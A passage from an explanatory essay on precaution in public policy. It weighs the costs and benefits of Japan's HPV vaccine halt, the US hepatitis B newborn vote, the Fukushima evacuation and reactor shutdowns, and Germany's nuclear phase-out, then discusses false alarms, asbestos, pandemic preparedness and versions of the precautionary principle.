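In Niigata prefecture, researchers tested women aged 20 and 21 who came for cervical screening. Sekine and colleagues report that 1.3% of those born in fiscal 1993 were infected with HPV 16 or 18, and 31% had been vaccinated. Among those born from 1994 to 1998, about 90% had been vaccinated, and the infection rate fell to 0.5% or less. Among those born in fiscal 1999, only 42% of the sample had been vaccinated, and the infection rate rose to 1.7%, though this figure is uncertain because it reflects only about 11 infections among 646 women.

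Rates of abnormal screening smears followed the same pattern. *Dynamic changes in Japan's prevalence of abnormal findings in cervical cytology* found abnormal cells in 3.96% of 20-year-olds born from 1990 to 1993, before the vaccine was available, and in 3.01% of those born in 1994 and 1995. In a later study of 24 municipalities, the rate among women born in fiscal 2000 was 5.0%, close to what the researchers predicted if Japan had never introduced the vaccine.

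An abnormal smear does not confirm a precancer, and many abnormalities disappear without treatment. Women born in 2000 turned 26 in 2026, so it is too early to see most of the cancers Simms and colleagues predicted. But rates of the early changes that can lead to cancer have moved in the predicted direction, first falling and then rising again.

### Recovery and catch-up

Coverage began to rise before the halt ended. In 2020 the ministry advised local governments to mail information about the vaccine to eligible girls, and about a quarter of those born in fiscal 2005 and 2006 received a dose at the routine age. In November 2021 the ministry's advisers found no particular safety concern and concluded that the benefits clearly outweighed the risks. The active recommendation resumed in April 2022, along with free catch-up doses for women born in fiscal 1997 to 2007.

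The catch-up program was due to end in March 2025, but demand surged in the summer of 2024 and some women could not get the vaccine. The government gave anyone who had started by the deadline another year to finish. More than 1.1 million women had a first catch-up dose in fiscal 2024, according to the health ministry's *Status of HPV Vaccination* (2026). The table combines Yagi and colleagues' figures for the routine ages with newer ones from Yagi's paper for the ministry, *Cumulative HPV Vaccination Coverage to the End of Fiscal 2025* (2026).

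| Fiscal year of birth | First dose at the routine age | First dose by March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 68.4% | 80.8% |
| 2000 | 14.0% | 49.7% |
| 2001 | 1.5% | 43.0% |
| 2002 | 0.8% | 45.7% |
| 2003 | 1.7% | 46.4% |
| 2004 | 10.2% | 51.4% |
| 2006 | 25.2% | 51.7% |

Simms and colleagues also modeled a recovery in which Japan restored routine coverage to 70% in 2020 and vaccinated half of the girls aged 13 to 20 who had missed out. This recovery would have prevented about 60% of the extra deaths, leaving 2,000 or more. Japan came close to vaccinating half, but years later than in the model. Women born in fiscal 2001 mostly had their first dose at 22 or 23, when many had probably already been exposed to the virus. A Danish study that Sekine and colleagues cite found no clear reduction in cancer among women vaccinated at 20 or older. The catch-up program will probably prevent some of the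 deaths, but fewer than the modeled recovery would have.

Routine vaccination has not recovered either. Among girls born in fiscal 2009, who reached the end of the routine age range in March 2026, 55% had received a dose, well below both the level before the halt and the World Health Organization's target of 90%.

### Why the halt lasted more than eight years

A halt of a few months in 2013 would have been defensible. The ministry did not know how often the symptoms occurred, and a short wait would have done little harm, because girls were eligible for the free vaccine for about five school years and few 12-year-olds are exposed to HPV. A girl who waited six months could still be vaccinated in time, provided that someone then told her to get the vaccine. Delaying a COVID-19 vaccine by a week during an outbreak could do more harm than that six-month wait.

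The problem with the halt was the condition for ending it. According to the health ministry's *Report on the Status of HPV Vaccination* (2025), the committee decided in 2013 that the halt was to last until the frequency of persistent pain, for which a causal link to the vaccine "could not be denied", became clearer and the government could inform the public properly. The committee set no deadline and did not say what frequency would be low enough. No study can completely rule out a causal link, so a cautious official could always ask for another study.

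Within months, by January 2014, the committee had concluded that the vaccine had not caused the symptoms and that they were psychosomatic, meaning that the girls' suffering was real but doctors could find no physical disease behind it. Ellingson and colleagues describe headlines such as "Committee Says It's All in Their Head" and protests from the victims' group in response. The ministry left the halt in place and called for more research. According to Ellingson and colleagues, this cycle repeated for years.

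Fear of blame may help to explain the delay, as with the AstraZeneca suspensions. If the ministry had resumed its recommendation and another girl had ended up in a wheelchair, her parents and the newspapers would have blamed the ministry. A woman who gets cervical cancer in 2040 may never connect it with a committee meeting in 2014, and the officials who attended will have retired. The ministry could also point out that it had not banned the vaccine. Criticism of the delay came mainly from doctors and from abroad. In 2015 the World Health Organization's vaccine safety committee warned that "policy decisions based on weak evidence" could do real harm.

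The halt also increased the public fear that kept it in place. Yagi and colleagues cite research by Heidi Larson and others that found public concern grew the longer the halt continued. Parents could reasonably infer that the government knew of something wrong with the vaccine, because it had stopped recommending it and had not started again.

Evidence could have ended the halt much sooner. About 2.5 million girls born in fiscal years 1994 to 1999 had already received the vaccine and could have been studied, and Nagoya collected the answers to its survey in about two months. If the committee had said in 2013 that it would resume the recommendation unless vaccinated girls had, say, 50% more of the serious symptoms than unvaccinated girls, a larger survey of the same kind could have settled the matter by 2015. Critics would probably still have objected, but the ministry could have defended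 its decision by citing a rule set in advance.

### The US vote on hepatitis B vaccine for newborns

The United States also weakened a firm vaccine recommendation more recently. On December 5, 2025, the CDC's vaccine advisory committee dropped its advice that every newborn should get the hepatitis B vaccine. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had dismissed all the committee's previous members in June. Hepatitis B attacks the liver, and about 90% of infections caught at birth become chronic. Under the new advice, if the mother tests negative, the parents would decide with a doctor whether and when to vaccinate. If they declined the dose at birth, they would wait at least two months.

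The administration's lawyers argued that the changes to vaccine policy came from different interpretations of the data (NPR, *Federal judge halts RFK Jr.'s changes to children's vaccine policies*, 2026). They defended the wider cuts to the childhood schedule by calling American recommendations "a high outlier in the international community" (Christensen, Howard and McPhillips, *US judge blocks Kennedy's efforts to overhaul US vaccine policy*, 2026). But *Hepatitis B Vaccination at Birth* (2026), a review in *Pediatrics*, found that delaying the first dose made it neither safer nor more effective.

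The modeled harm is small for any one baby. Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, describes a projection of up to 628 extra infections among babies born in a single year if a more limited approach replaced the universal dose. With about 3.6 million births a year, that is at most about one baby in 5,700. Some of those babies would catch the infection from mothers whom testing had missed. The review found no benefit from waiting that would justify even this small risk.

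Unlike Japan's halt, this one was soon challenged in court. On March 16, 2026, a federal judge blocked the committee's votes, ruling that Kennedy had improperly replaced its members and that the government had ignored its established scientific process. The administration appealed, and the case was still pending in October.

The effect of the vote itself is hard to determine. *Decrease in hepatitis B newborn vaccination could lead to disease resurgence* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) describes a study of 1.3 million infants. The share vaccinated at birth fell from an average of 80% in 2020–2022 to 65.6% in the first half of 2026. The decline began in 2023, long before the vote, so the committee can't have caused all of it. The old advice was also back in force for part of 2026. Vaccination also fell among babies whose mothers were known to have chronic hepatitis B, from at least 97% to 93.9%. These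 babies are in the most danger, and the committee had not weakened its advice for them.

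## Evacuation and reactor closures after the Fukushima accident

Two years before Japan stopped recommending the HPV vaccine, it took much larger precautions against radiation. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami killed about 20,000 people and cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The cooling systems failed, which severely damaged the cores of three reactors, and explosions over the next few days wrecked several reactor buildings. More than 100,000 people left the surrounding area, and by May 2012 Japan had shut down every reactor in the country. Germany shut down eight of its 17 reactors almost immediately and decided to close the rest by 2022.

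### Radiation doses and their effects

Millisieverts (mSv) measure a dose of radiation by its likely harm. People in Japan receive about 2.2 mSv a year from natural sources, according to UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on radiation. In its 2020 report, the committee estimated that adult evacuees received an average of less than 6 mSv from the accident in the first year, and that adults in the most affected towns where people stayed received an average of less than 4 mSv. Doses were this low partly by luck, because about 80% of the released material ended up over the Pacific.

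UNSCEAR found no documented harm to residents' health from the radiation, and thought any future increase in cancer was unlikely to be "discernible", meaning large enough to show up in disease statistics. For example, its models imply 16 to 50 extra thyroid cancers among girls who were under six or not yet born at the time. About 650 of these girls would normally develop the disease during their lives, and rates differ so much between unexposed prefectures that nobody could detect 50 more. The committee stresses that "no discernible increase" does not mean no risk.

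Doctors found far more thyroid cancers than expected when they screened Fukushima's children, with 116 confirmed or suspected cases among the 300,472 young people examined in the first round. One group of researchers blames radiation, but UNSCEAR and most other researchers think that sensitive ultrasound found tumors that would never have caused symptoms. When South Korea introduced widespread thyroid screening of adults, recorded cancers rose steeply there too, without any nuclear accident. The screening in Fukushima was itself a precaution, and UNSCEAR warns that unnecessary treatment may do more harm than the radiation did. Kataoka criticizes UNSCEAR's assessment as "unilateral" in *UNSCEAR 2020 Annual Report*, published by the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center.

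UNSCEAR also advises against estimating cancer deaths by multiplying tiny doses by large populations. Regulators commonly assume that risk rises in proportion to dose, at about a 5% chance of fatal cancer per 1,000 mSv. On that assumption, a dose of 1 mSv to each of a million people would kill 50 of them. The assumption is useful for setting cautious limits, but no study can confirm it at doses that small.

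### Deaths among evacuees

On the evening of March 11, the government ordered people within 3 km of the plant to leave, and the next day it extended the order to 20 km. About 78,000 people left in the first few days. *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency* (2023) reports that more than 50 hospital patients died during or soon after the evacuation, from causes such as kidney failure and hypothermia. About 40 died on the way from one hospital in Futaba, according to infoLibre's *Fifteen Years After Fukushima* (2026). An activist who took in evacuees said some people spent up to ten hours on buses before reaching a shelter.

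Many more people died over the following months and years. Japan counts "disaster-related deaths", which Jiji Press' *15 Years On* (2026) describes as deaths from injuries or existing illnesses that got worse, for example under the strain of living as an evacuee. The Reconstruction Agency's *Disaster-Related Deaths in the Great East Japan Earthquake* (2026) reports 3,810 such deaths by the end of 2025. Fukushima prefecture had 2,350 of them, more than the 1,831 people the disaster killed there directly. About 90% of the 2,350 were over 65.

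The nuclear accident did not cause all of these deaths, since tsunami survivors also died in shelters. In the rest of the country, there was about one disaster-related death for every ten direct ones. At that rate, Fukushima would have had about 190, which leaves more than 2,100 that probably resulted from the nuclear evacuation and the years of displacement. But the count depends on families applying and officials deciding whether the disaster contributed to a death, which is hard to judge for an 88-year-old with heart disease. Some of these people would have died within a year or two anyway, and other families may never have applied.

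Studies of nursing homes offer a better comparison. *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues, 2013) followed 715 people who had lived in five homes in Minamisoma. Their death rate after the evacuation was about 2.7 times the rate before it. The change varied greatly between homes, and one home had no increase, which suggests that how staff organized the move and the care afterward made a large difference.

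*Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher* (Murakami, Ono and colleagues, 2015) compared the life lost through evacuation with the life saved by avoiding radiation. It covered three nursing homes in Minamisoma, with 191 residents and 184 staff. The homes were 20 to 30 km from the plant, in the zone where the government had told people to stay indoors, but all three evacuated within two weeks because of fear of radiation and a shortage of medicine.

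The researchers compared residents' survival in the 90 days after the disaster with survival in the same homes before it. For radiation, they used cancer models based largely on survivors of the atomic bombs. The table gives the total days of life lost in each case:

| Scenario | Residents | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid evacuation, as actually happened | 11,000 | Not measured |
| Staying another 90 days at the actual radiation level | 1.7 | 26 |
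| Staying and receiving 20 mSv | 100 | 1,000 |
| Staying and receiving 100 mSv | 530 | 5,300 |

Evacuated nursing home residents lost an average of about 58 days of life each, or about 11,000 days in total. The radiation they avoided would have shortened their lives by minutes. Nursing homes in the nearby city of Soma did not evacuate, but their residents also died faster after the disaster. Their death rates suggest that about 880 of the 11,000 days would have been lost even without the evacuation.

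The 100 mSv row matters most for judging the decision, because nobody in March 2011 knew how large the doses would be. Even if staying would have exposed residents to about 250 times the dose they avoided, moving them that quickly would have taken about 20 times as much life from them as it saved. Cancer from radiation usually takes years to develop, so it is a much smaller danger to someone aged 85 than to someone aged 20.

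But the residents could not stay without staff, and the younger staff had much more to lose from radiation. Murakami and colleagues do not blame the homes for leaving. Supplies were running out, and the researchers could not estimate how many residents would have died if they had stayed for three months. It might have been better to move young staff out first, bring in older volunteers and medicine, and transfer residents only when another home was ready for them.

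### The first days and the years that followed

For most people near the plant, leaving in the first days was a reasonable precaution. Reactor buildings were exploding, many radiation monitors had lost power, and a change in the wind could have carried far more of the radioactive material over land. UNSCEAR estimates that the evacuation spared adults in some places up to about 40 millisieverts. It also estimates that the evacuation spared infants' thyroids up to 500 milligrays, while evacuated infants received 30 milligrays or less on average. A healthy family could avoid that danger with a few hours' drive. But moving hospital patients with the same urgency and without adequate care was a mistake.

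The long displacement is harder to defend. By the beginning of April 2011, the release had fallen to less than a thousandth of its peak rate, and officials could by then measure the contamination in each town. Yet The Japan News' *Fukushima Towns Only Back to 20% of Population Before Nuclear Disaster* (2026) reports that the first of the evacuated municipalities did not reopen until April 2014, and part of Futaba stayed closed until August 2022. The population of the evacuated areas has fallen from 88,330 to 17,818. Naraha, which reopened in 2015, has 55% of its former population, but Futaba has under 3%. Seven municipalities still have areas closed to residents.

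The relocation probably caused more deaths than it prevented, even on generous assumptions about its benefits. UNSCEAR counts about 118,000 evacuees. If each of them avoided 40 mSv, the highest average for any town, the usual assumption of a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert gives about 240 deaths prevented. Lifetime doses can be up to four times those of the first year, which would raise the figure to just under 1,000 if everyone had otherwise stayed for life. That is still less than half of the more than 2,100 deaths probably linked to the evacuation and displacement, and most evacuees avoided much less than 40 mSv. In 2017, Philip Thomas and colleagues weighed the cost of relocation against the life expectancy it saved and concluded that long-term relocation was not justified for anyone at Fukushima.

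Such calculations leave out some good reasons for staying away. Parents may reasonably refuse to raise a child on contaminated ground even if the risk is small, and few people want to live in a town with no shops or doctors. A shorter evacuation order, combined with money to resettle for those who did not want to return, would have let people choose. Instead, years passed and they settled elsewhere.

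Fear of radiation now seems to be greater farther from the plant. *Evolving Public Awareness of Radiation in Post-Disaster Japan* (Takamura, 2026) reports a 2024 survey of 5,257 adults, in which Fukushima residents knew more about radiation than people in other prefectures and thought the health risks were lower. Knowledge may have reduced their fear, but the most worried residents may also have moved away.

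### Japan's closed reactors and cold homes

Closing a reactor can do harm only indirectly, because something must replace its electricity or people must use less. If coal replaces it, the smoke kills people, much as the switch from planes to cars did. If the replacement is expensive, people may heat their homes less in winter, and cold strains the heart and lungs.

Nuclear power had supplied more than a quarter of Japan's electricity. Apart from two reactors that ran for about a year, none operated between May 2012 and August 2015, and utilities burned imported gas, oil and coal instead. Electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions but much less in others, mainly depending on how much each utility had relied on nuclear power. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi used these differences to estimate how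 much the higher prices reduced electricity use, and whether more people died in very cold weather as a result.

They estimated that higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, which have 28% of its population. If the rest of the country was affected equally, the total would be about 4,600, but the cities may not be typical. Oil prices and a weaker yen also made imported fuel more expensive, so the closures caused only part of the price increase. People also saved electricity for other reasons, including government campaigns. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found that those campaigns increased deaths on very hot days because people used less air conditioning, a harm separate from the power shortage.

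Neidell and colleagues compare these deaths with those from the accident and conclude that the shutdown did more harm than good. But the accident had already happened, so the benefit of closing the other reactors was a lower chance of another accident.

The chance of another major accident may not have been small. Japan's reactors had run for about 1,500 reactor-years by 2011, with one major accident. At that rate, 50 reactors running for four years would have about a 13% chance of another. If that accident would have caused as many deaths as the evacuation and displacement at Fukushima, the closures prevented about 300 deaths on average, fewer than the lower estimate of deaths from cold. But one accident is very little evidence for a rate, and assuming a deadlier accident could reverse the comparison.

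### Germany's closed reactors and coal smoke

In Germany, the harm came mainly from air pollution. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, examined the closure of more than half of the country's nuclear capacity after the accident. They used hourly data on each power plant's output and machine learning to predict what the plants would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. The difference between predicted and actual output is the effect of the closures. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. They then estimated how much pollution the additional coal produced, how many people breathed it, and how many would die as a result.

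A 2019 working paper version of the study put the cost to society at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths due to air pollution. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes the working paper's estimate of 1,100 extra deaths a year. The published version gives a range of €3 billion to €8 billion, still mostly from deaths, so the true number of extra deaths may be only several hundred a year. The estimate changed because the analysis was revised, which shows how much the result depends on modeling choices.

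Even 1,100 deaths a year would be about one for every 75,000 people in Germany, which is a rare danger. About 900,000 people die there each year, so the extra deaths would not be visible in the national figures. No doctor can tell which patient with heart disease would have lived if a particular reactor had stayed open. Because deaths from coal smoke are known only through statistical estimates, a government can overlook them more easily than the evacuation deaths at Fukushima, which have names and case files.

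The method also resembles the one that UNSCEAR rejects for radiation, because it multiplies a small increase in exposure by a very large population. There is a fairly good reason to count deaths from a little extra soot but not from a little extra radiation. Researchers have measured higher death rates at the pollution levels found in ordinary cities, so the estimate for soot does not extrapolate as far. But the exact number of deaths is uncertain for both.

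Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. By 2011 the world's civil reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, with two major accidents, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors would have a major accident about every 700 years. If an accident would cost €300 billion, closing them would prevent an average of about €400 million of damage a year. To justify a cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, policymakers would have to overestimate the risk by a factor of about 7 to 19. But if an accident near a large German city would cost €3 trillion, the closures would be worth about €4 billion a year, within the range of their estimated cost.

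### Reasons for closing reactors anyway

Although fear contributed to the shutdowns, stopping the reactors for inspection was reasonable, because the regulator had missed a danger at Fukushima and nobody in 2011 could be sure it had not missed others. In 2008 the plant's owner, TEPCO, had calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 meters could strike the plant, but it did not build defenses against one. In 2012 a commission set up by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and TEPCO. Japan created a new regulator that year and issued stricter standards in 2013, so the reactor shutdown, unlike the HPV halt, had a written test for ending it. But reviews took years, and local opposition and lawsuits delayed some restarts further. Restarting the safest reactors sooner could have prevented some of the deaths from cold.

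The accident could also have been much worse. Two weeks after the tsunami, the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission gave the prime minister a worst-case scenario in which spent fuel overheated and people up to 250 km away, including in Tokyo, might have to leave. Deaths from radiation are a poor measure of such a disaster because they leave out the loss of people's homes and the cost to the economy.

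Some people oppose nuclear power because of its waste or because the technology can help countries make weapons, concerns that estimates of accident deaths do not cover. These are weaker reasons to close existing reactors than to avoid building new ones, since Germany must store decades of waste either way. Germany's decision to close its reactors after Fukushima also partly restored an older plan. A 2002 law had provided for a phase-out, and Angela Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives only months before the accident.

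The estimated harm depends on what replaces the reactors, and that changes over time. Closing a reactor does less harm when the replacement is wind and solar power that would otherwise go to waste, and more when coal plants have to run harder. Multiplying 1,100 deaths a year by the number of years since 2011 therefore would not give a reliable total.

Japan is now returning to nuclear power. In February 2025 the government dropped its aim of relying on nuclear power as little as possible, and planned for it to supply about 20% of electricity in 2040. In January 2026 TEPCO restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the company's first restart since the accident. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023. Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the exit a serious strategic mistake in January 2026, but it will be hard to undo. Demolition crews blew up the cooling towers at the Gundremmingen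 plant in October 2025.

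## False alarms, late alarms and the precautionary principle

People who write about overreaction choose precautions that turned out badly, so cases like Fukushima's nursing homes and Japan's missing HPV doses can't show that governments should take fewer precautions in general.

Suppose a government guards against 100 dangers, each with a 10% chance of being real. Each precaution causes 5 deaths, and each real danger would have killed 100 people. Taking all 100 precautions causes 500 deaths and prevents about 1,000. A critic could still list about 90 false alarms, and the successes would be easy to overlook because no disaster happened. For example, governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, so nobody saw how bad the damage would otherwise have become, and some critics of regulation have called the damage a false alarm.

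Supporters of precaution select their cases too. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a collection of cases in which authorities had ignored early signs of harm. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume, Hansen and Tickner report that the editors had also asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones. A collection made up only of missed dangers or only of false alarms can't show how often precaution is right.

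### Counting false alarms

*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) examined 88 cases that other writers had described as overregulation, most of them drawn from a few sources. Only four met the paper's definition of a false alarm, which required that regulators had acted against a suspected risk and that later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the activity did not pose that risk.

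| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, causes bladder cancer in rats, but apparently through a mechanism that doesn't apply to people. The United States required a warning label on it from 1977. The other three false alarms were a 1976 campaign to vaccinate all Americans against a swine flu that never spread, the planting of extra corn in 1971 as a precaution against a crop disease that did little damage that year, and regulators' reluctance to let companies kill bacteria in food with radiation.

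Hansen and Tickner counted how many of the critics' examples meet a strict definition of a false alarm. Their count doesn't show that the fear of false alarms is misplaced, which is what they conclude, because nobody has counted all the precautions that governments have taken. More than a third of the cases were also unresolved, and some of those may yet prove to be false alarms.

The definition also leaves out most of the harm that precaution can do. Radiation at Fukushima was a real risk, so the hurried evacuation of nursing homes would not count as a false alarm, no matter how many residents it killed. The switch from flying to driving after September 11 would not count either, because no regulator ordered it. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was classified as an alarm without regulation, although it led many British parents to refuse the vaccine.

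The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox raised a different objection in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), arguing that the researchers had labeled many uncertain risks as real without evidence of harm. He said they had sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and sometimes read ambiguous statistical associations as cause and effect. Hansen and Tickner accept that the classification is partly subjective and that other researchers might get a different number.

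Hansen and Tickner are more persuasive on individual cases. Zeckhauser and Sunstein say that the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 ended the construction of new American reactors, but Hansen and Tickner point out that orders had already collapsed. Utilities ordered only 11 reactors between 1975 and 1978, because borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing slowly. Fear did not cause this collapse, though it may have prevented a recovery.

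The sociologist Allan Mazur found far more false alarms. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, 13 of 31 public warnings about health from 1948 to 1971 were mistaken. Much of the difference is probably because Mazur counted warnings whether or not a government acted on them, and took his cases from an earlier researcher's list of public controversies, not from a list of supposed mistakes. Warnings that came from ordinary research at recognized scientific institutions were right more often than those from officials or campaigners. The amount of news coverage was unrelated to whether a warning was right.

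### Asbestos

Asbestos is a fire-resistant mineral that manufacturers put into insulation, brakes and building materials. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, trace the warnings back to 1898, when Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. The next year a London doctor saw a 33-year-old patient who claimed to be the only survivor of ten people in one workroom. The doctor reported this to a government inquiry in 1906, but nobody checked the claim. That year, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women who worked with asbestos textiles.

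In 1930, a British government study of 363 asbestos workers found that a quarter of them had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. Two thirds of those who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years had the disease. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931, but they covered only parts of manufacturing, and the authorities brought just two prosecutions before 1969. In 1955, the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-exposed workers at one factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. By 1964, most experts accepted that asbestos also caused mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that can develop after only months of exposure. Britain did not ban all asbestos until 1999.

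Asbestos-related diseases still kill about 5,000 people a year in Great Britain, and mesothelioma alone killed 2,146 in 2024, according to *Asbestos-related disease statistics, Great Britain 2026* (2026). Gee and Greenberg give a projection from around 2000 of 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in the European Union over 35 years. They also cite an estimate, from a study for Greenpeace, that the Netherlands would have had 34,000 fewer victims, out of an expected 52,600, if it had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993.

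The long delay between exposure and illness made the danger easy to dismiss. Asbestos diseases typically appear 10 to 40 years after exposure, and factories were gradually becoming less dusty. Whenever workers fell ill, employers could blame the old conditions and say the new ones were safe, which nobody could disprove for another 20 years. The factory's annual party also made the work look safer than it was, because workers saw healthy pensioners there but not the colleagues who had died.

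Supporters of precaution often cite asbestos, but it is only partly a case of waiting for proof. In 1898 the evidence was thin, and an inspector who wanted action needed something like the precautionary principle. By 1931 the government had proof that the dust caused asbestosis, and stricter enforcement would also have prevented many of the cancers that doctors discovered later. The danger to workers was also never rare, so the case shows that authorities can neglect a large danger for decades, but it isn't evidence that people underestimate small ones.

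### Pandemic preparedness

Severe pandemics are a better example of a neglected rare danger, because they are unlikely in any given year. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, set up by the World Bank and the World Health Organization, published *A World at Risk* in September 2019, a few months before COVID-19 appeared. It warned of a "very real threat" that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. The board reviewed the recommendations of earlier panels and found that governments had carried out many of them poorly or not at all. It described "a cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments spend money during an outbreak and lose interest afterward.

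The board put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person a year in most countries. At $2 for each of 8 billion people, that is $16 billion a year, or $1.6 trillion over a century. Business Standard's *World is more vulnerable to pandemics despite Covid-19 lessons, warns WHO* reports the board's later estimate that pandemic disruption could cost the world more than $50 trillion in output between 2020 and 2030. Over a century with one such pandemic, the spending would pay for itself if it reduced the loss by just over 3%. But spending doesn't guarantee even that reduction. A 2019 index ranked the United States and Britain as the world's two best-prepared countries, and both did badly in 2020.

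The neglect continued after COVID-19. In May, the board's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026) concluded that the world was no safer from pandemics and that development assistance had fallen to levels last seen in 2009. Vaccines for mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, took almost two years to reach affected poor countries, longer than COVID-19 vaccines had taken. The board exists to call for more preparation, but the figures on aid and delays don't depend on that purpose. In September, political leaders at the United Nations renewed their commitment to preventing pandemics, according to WHO's *World leaders renew commitment to protect the world from future pandemics* (2026).

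### Weak and strong forms of the principle

The best-known weak form of the precautionary principle is in the declaration from the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This rules out one excuse for doing nothing but leaves open how much to do. Strong forms require action against any possible serious harm, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high, and some forbid an activity until its supporters prove it safe.

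Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. In March 2021 it would have forbidden governments both to use the AstraZeneca vaccine, because of the risk of blood clots, and to suspend it, because of the risk from COVID-19. According to Sunstein, people think the principle gives clear guidance only because they notice one risk and overlook the other.

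The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued more broadly against precaution in *Searching for Safety* (1988). People learn what is safe by trying things and correcting their mistakes, so a rule that forbids any trial that might go wrong also prevents them from discovering safer methods. Wealth also protects people by paying for hospitals, sturdy buildings and clean water, and costly regulation reduces that wealth. In 1999 the economists Randall Lutter, John Morrall and Kip Viscusi estimated that every $15 million in regulatory costs leads to one death. The estimate is uncertain, partly because ill health also makes people poorer. Trial and error also depends on seeing mistakes while they are small enough to correct, and the harm from asbestos took decades to appear.

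Graham and Wiener recommend comparing the target risk with the countervailing risks by how likely and severe each one is, how many people it affects and when, how good the evidence is, and whether the harm falls on different people. They also recommend looking for a measure that reduces both risks. Hansen and Tickner describe one such measure. In the 1970s, American regulators considered banning nitrites from cured meat because they can form cancer-causing chemicals, but nitrites also prevent botulism. In 1978 the government instead required bacon makers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar substance, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year, nearly all bacon was free of any cancer-causing chemicals that inspectors could confirm, and it was still protected against botulism.

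Such comparisons are hardest when nobody can estimate the probabilities. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a precautionary principle for that situation in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), borrowing conditions from John Rawls. Decision-makers should choose the option with the least bad worst case if:

- they have no reliable probabilities;
- they care relatively little about the gains they would give up;
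- the other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept;
- all the outcomes they consider are realistic possibilities.

Gardiner thinks climate change may meet these conditions. The AstraZeneca vaccine did not, because regulators could estimate the risks within weeks and the gains they would give up were lives saved. A rule this narrow would not have recommended the precautions taken in most of the known false alarms, but it also gives no guidance on most decisions that regulators face.

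Daniel Steel's version in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) covers more cases. Steel adds a consistency requirement: the rule that recommends a precaution must not also forbid it. If a slight suspicion of harm is enough to close a reactor, a slight suspicion that closing it would cause harm is enough to keep it open, so the rule can't recommend closure. A regulator would need a rule that demands stronger evidence or more serious harm. If several precautions pass this test, Steel says to choose the one with the lowest cost. The consistency requirement answers Sunstein's objection because the rule no longer forbids everything, but regulators must still judge how much evidence is enough.

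### Ruin and irreversible loss

Some harms would leave nobody to learn from the mistake. In a 2014 paper on the precautionary principle, Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails when the possible loss is ruin, such as the extinction of humanity. A gambler who repeatedly bets everything is certain to go broke eventually, even if the odds are good each time. If an activity has a one-in-1,000 chance of destroying humanity each year, the chance that it does so within 1,000 years is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. Taleb and colleagues would therefore put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to take such a risk, however small it looks.

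They apply this only to harm that can spread without limit. In their view, nuclear accidents don't qualify because the damage stays fairly local, but genetically modified crops do because they can spread and might disrupt ecosystems worldwide. Many biologists reject the claim about crops. In 2016 the US National Academies found no evidence that food from such crops was less safe than other food, though this doesn't fully answer the worry about ecosystems.

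The arithmetic also assumes that the yearly risk never falls. If it starts at one in 1,000 but people learn to halve it every ten years, the total chance of ruin never exceeds about 2%, instead of approaching certainty. That may still be far too high when everyone's life is at stake.

In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein accepts a limited precautionary principle. When the worst outcome would be catastrophic, regulators should give it special attention, even if they can't say how likely it is, and pay for a margin of safety. Unlike Taleb and colleagues, Sunstein still wants regulators to consider what the precaution costs and whether it creates dangers of its own.

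Precautions can also cause irreversible losses. A patient may die waiting for a delayed medicine, and a society that had banned rockets as too dangerous could be destroyed by an asteroid it was unable to deflect. Irreversibility therefore doesn't automatically favor the cautious choice, and a principle against ruin is a clear guide only when one option carries much more of the risk than the others.

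### Errors in the argument behind a small probability

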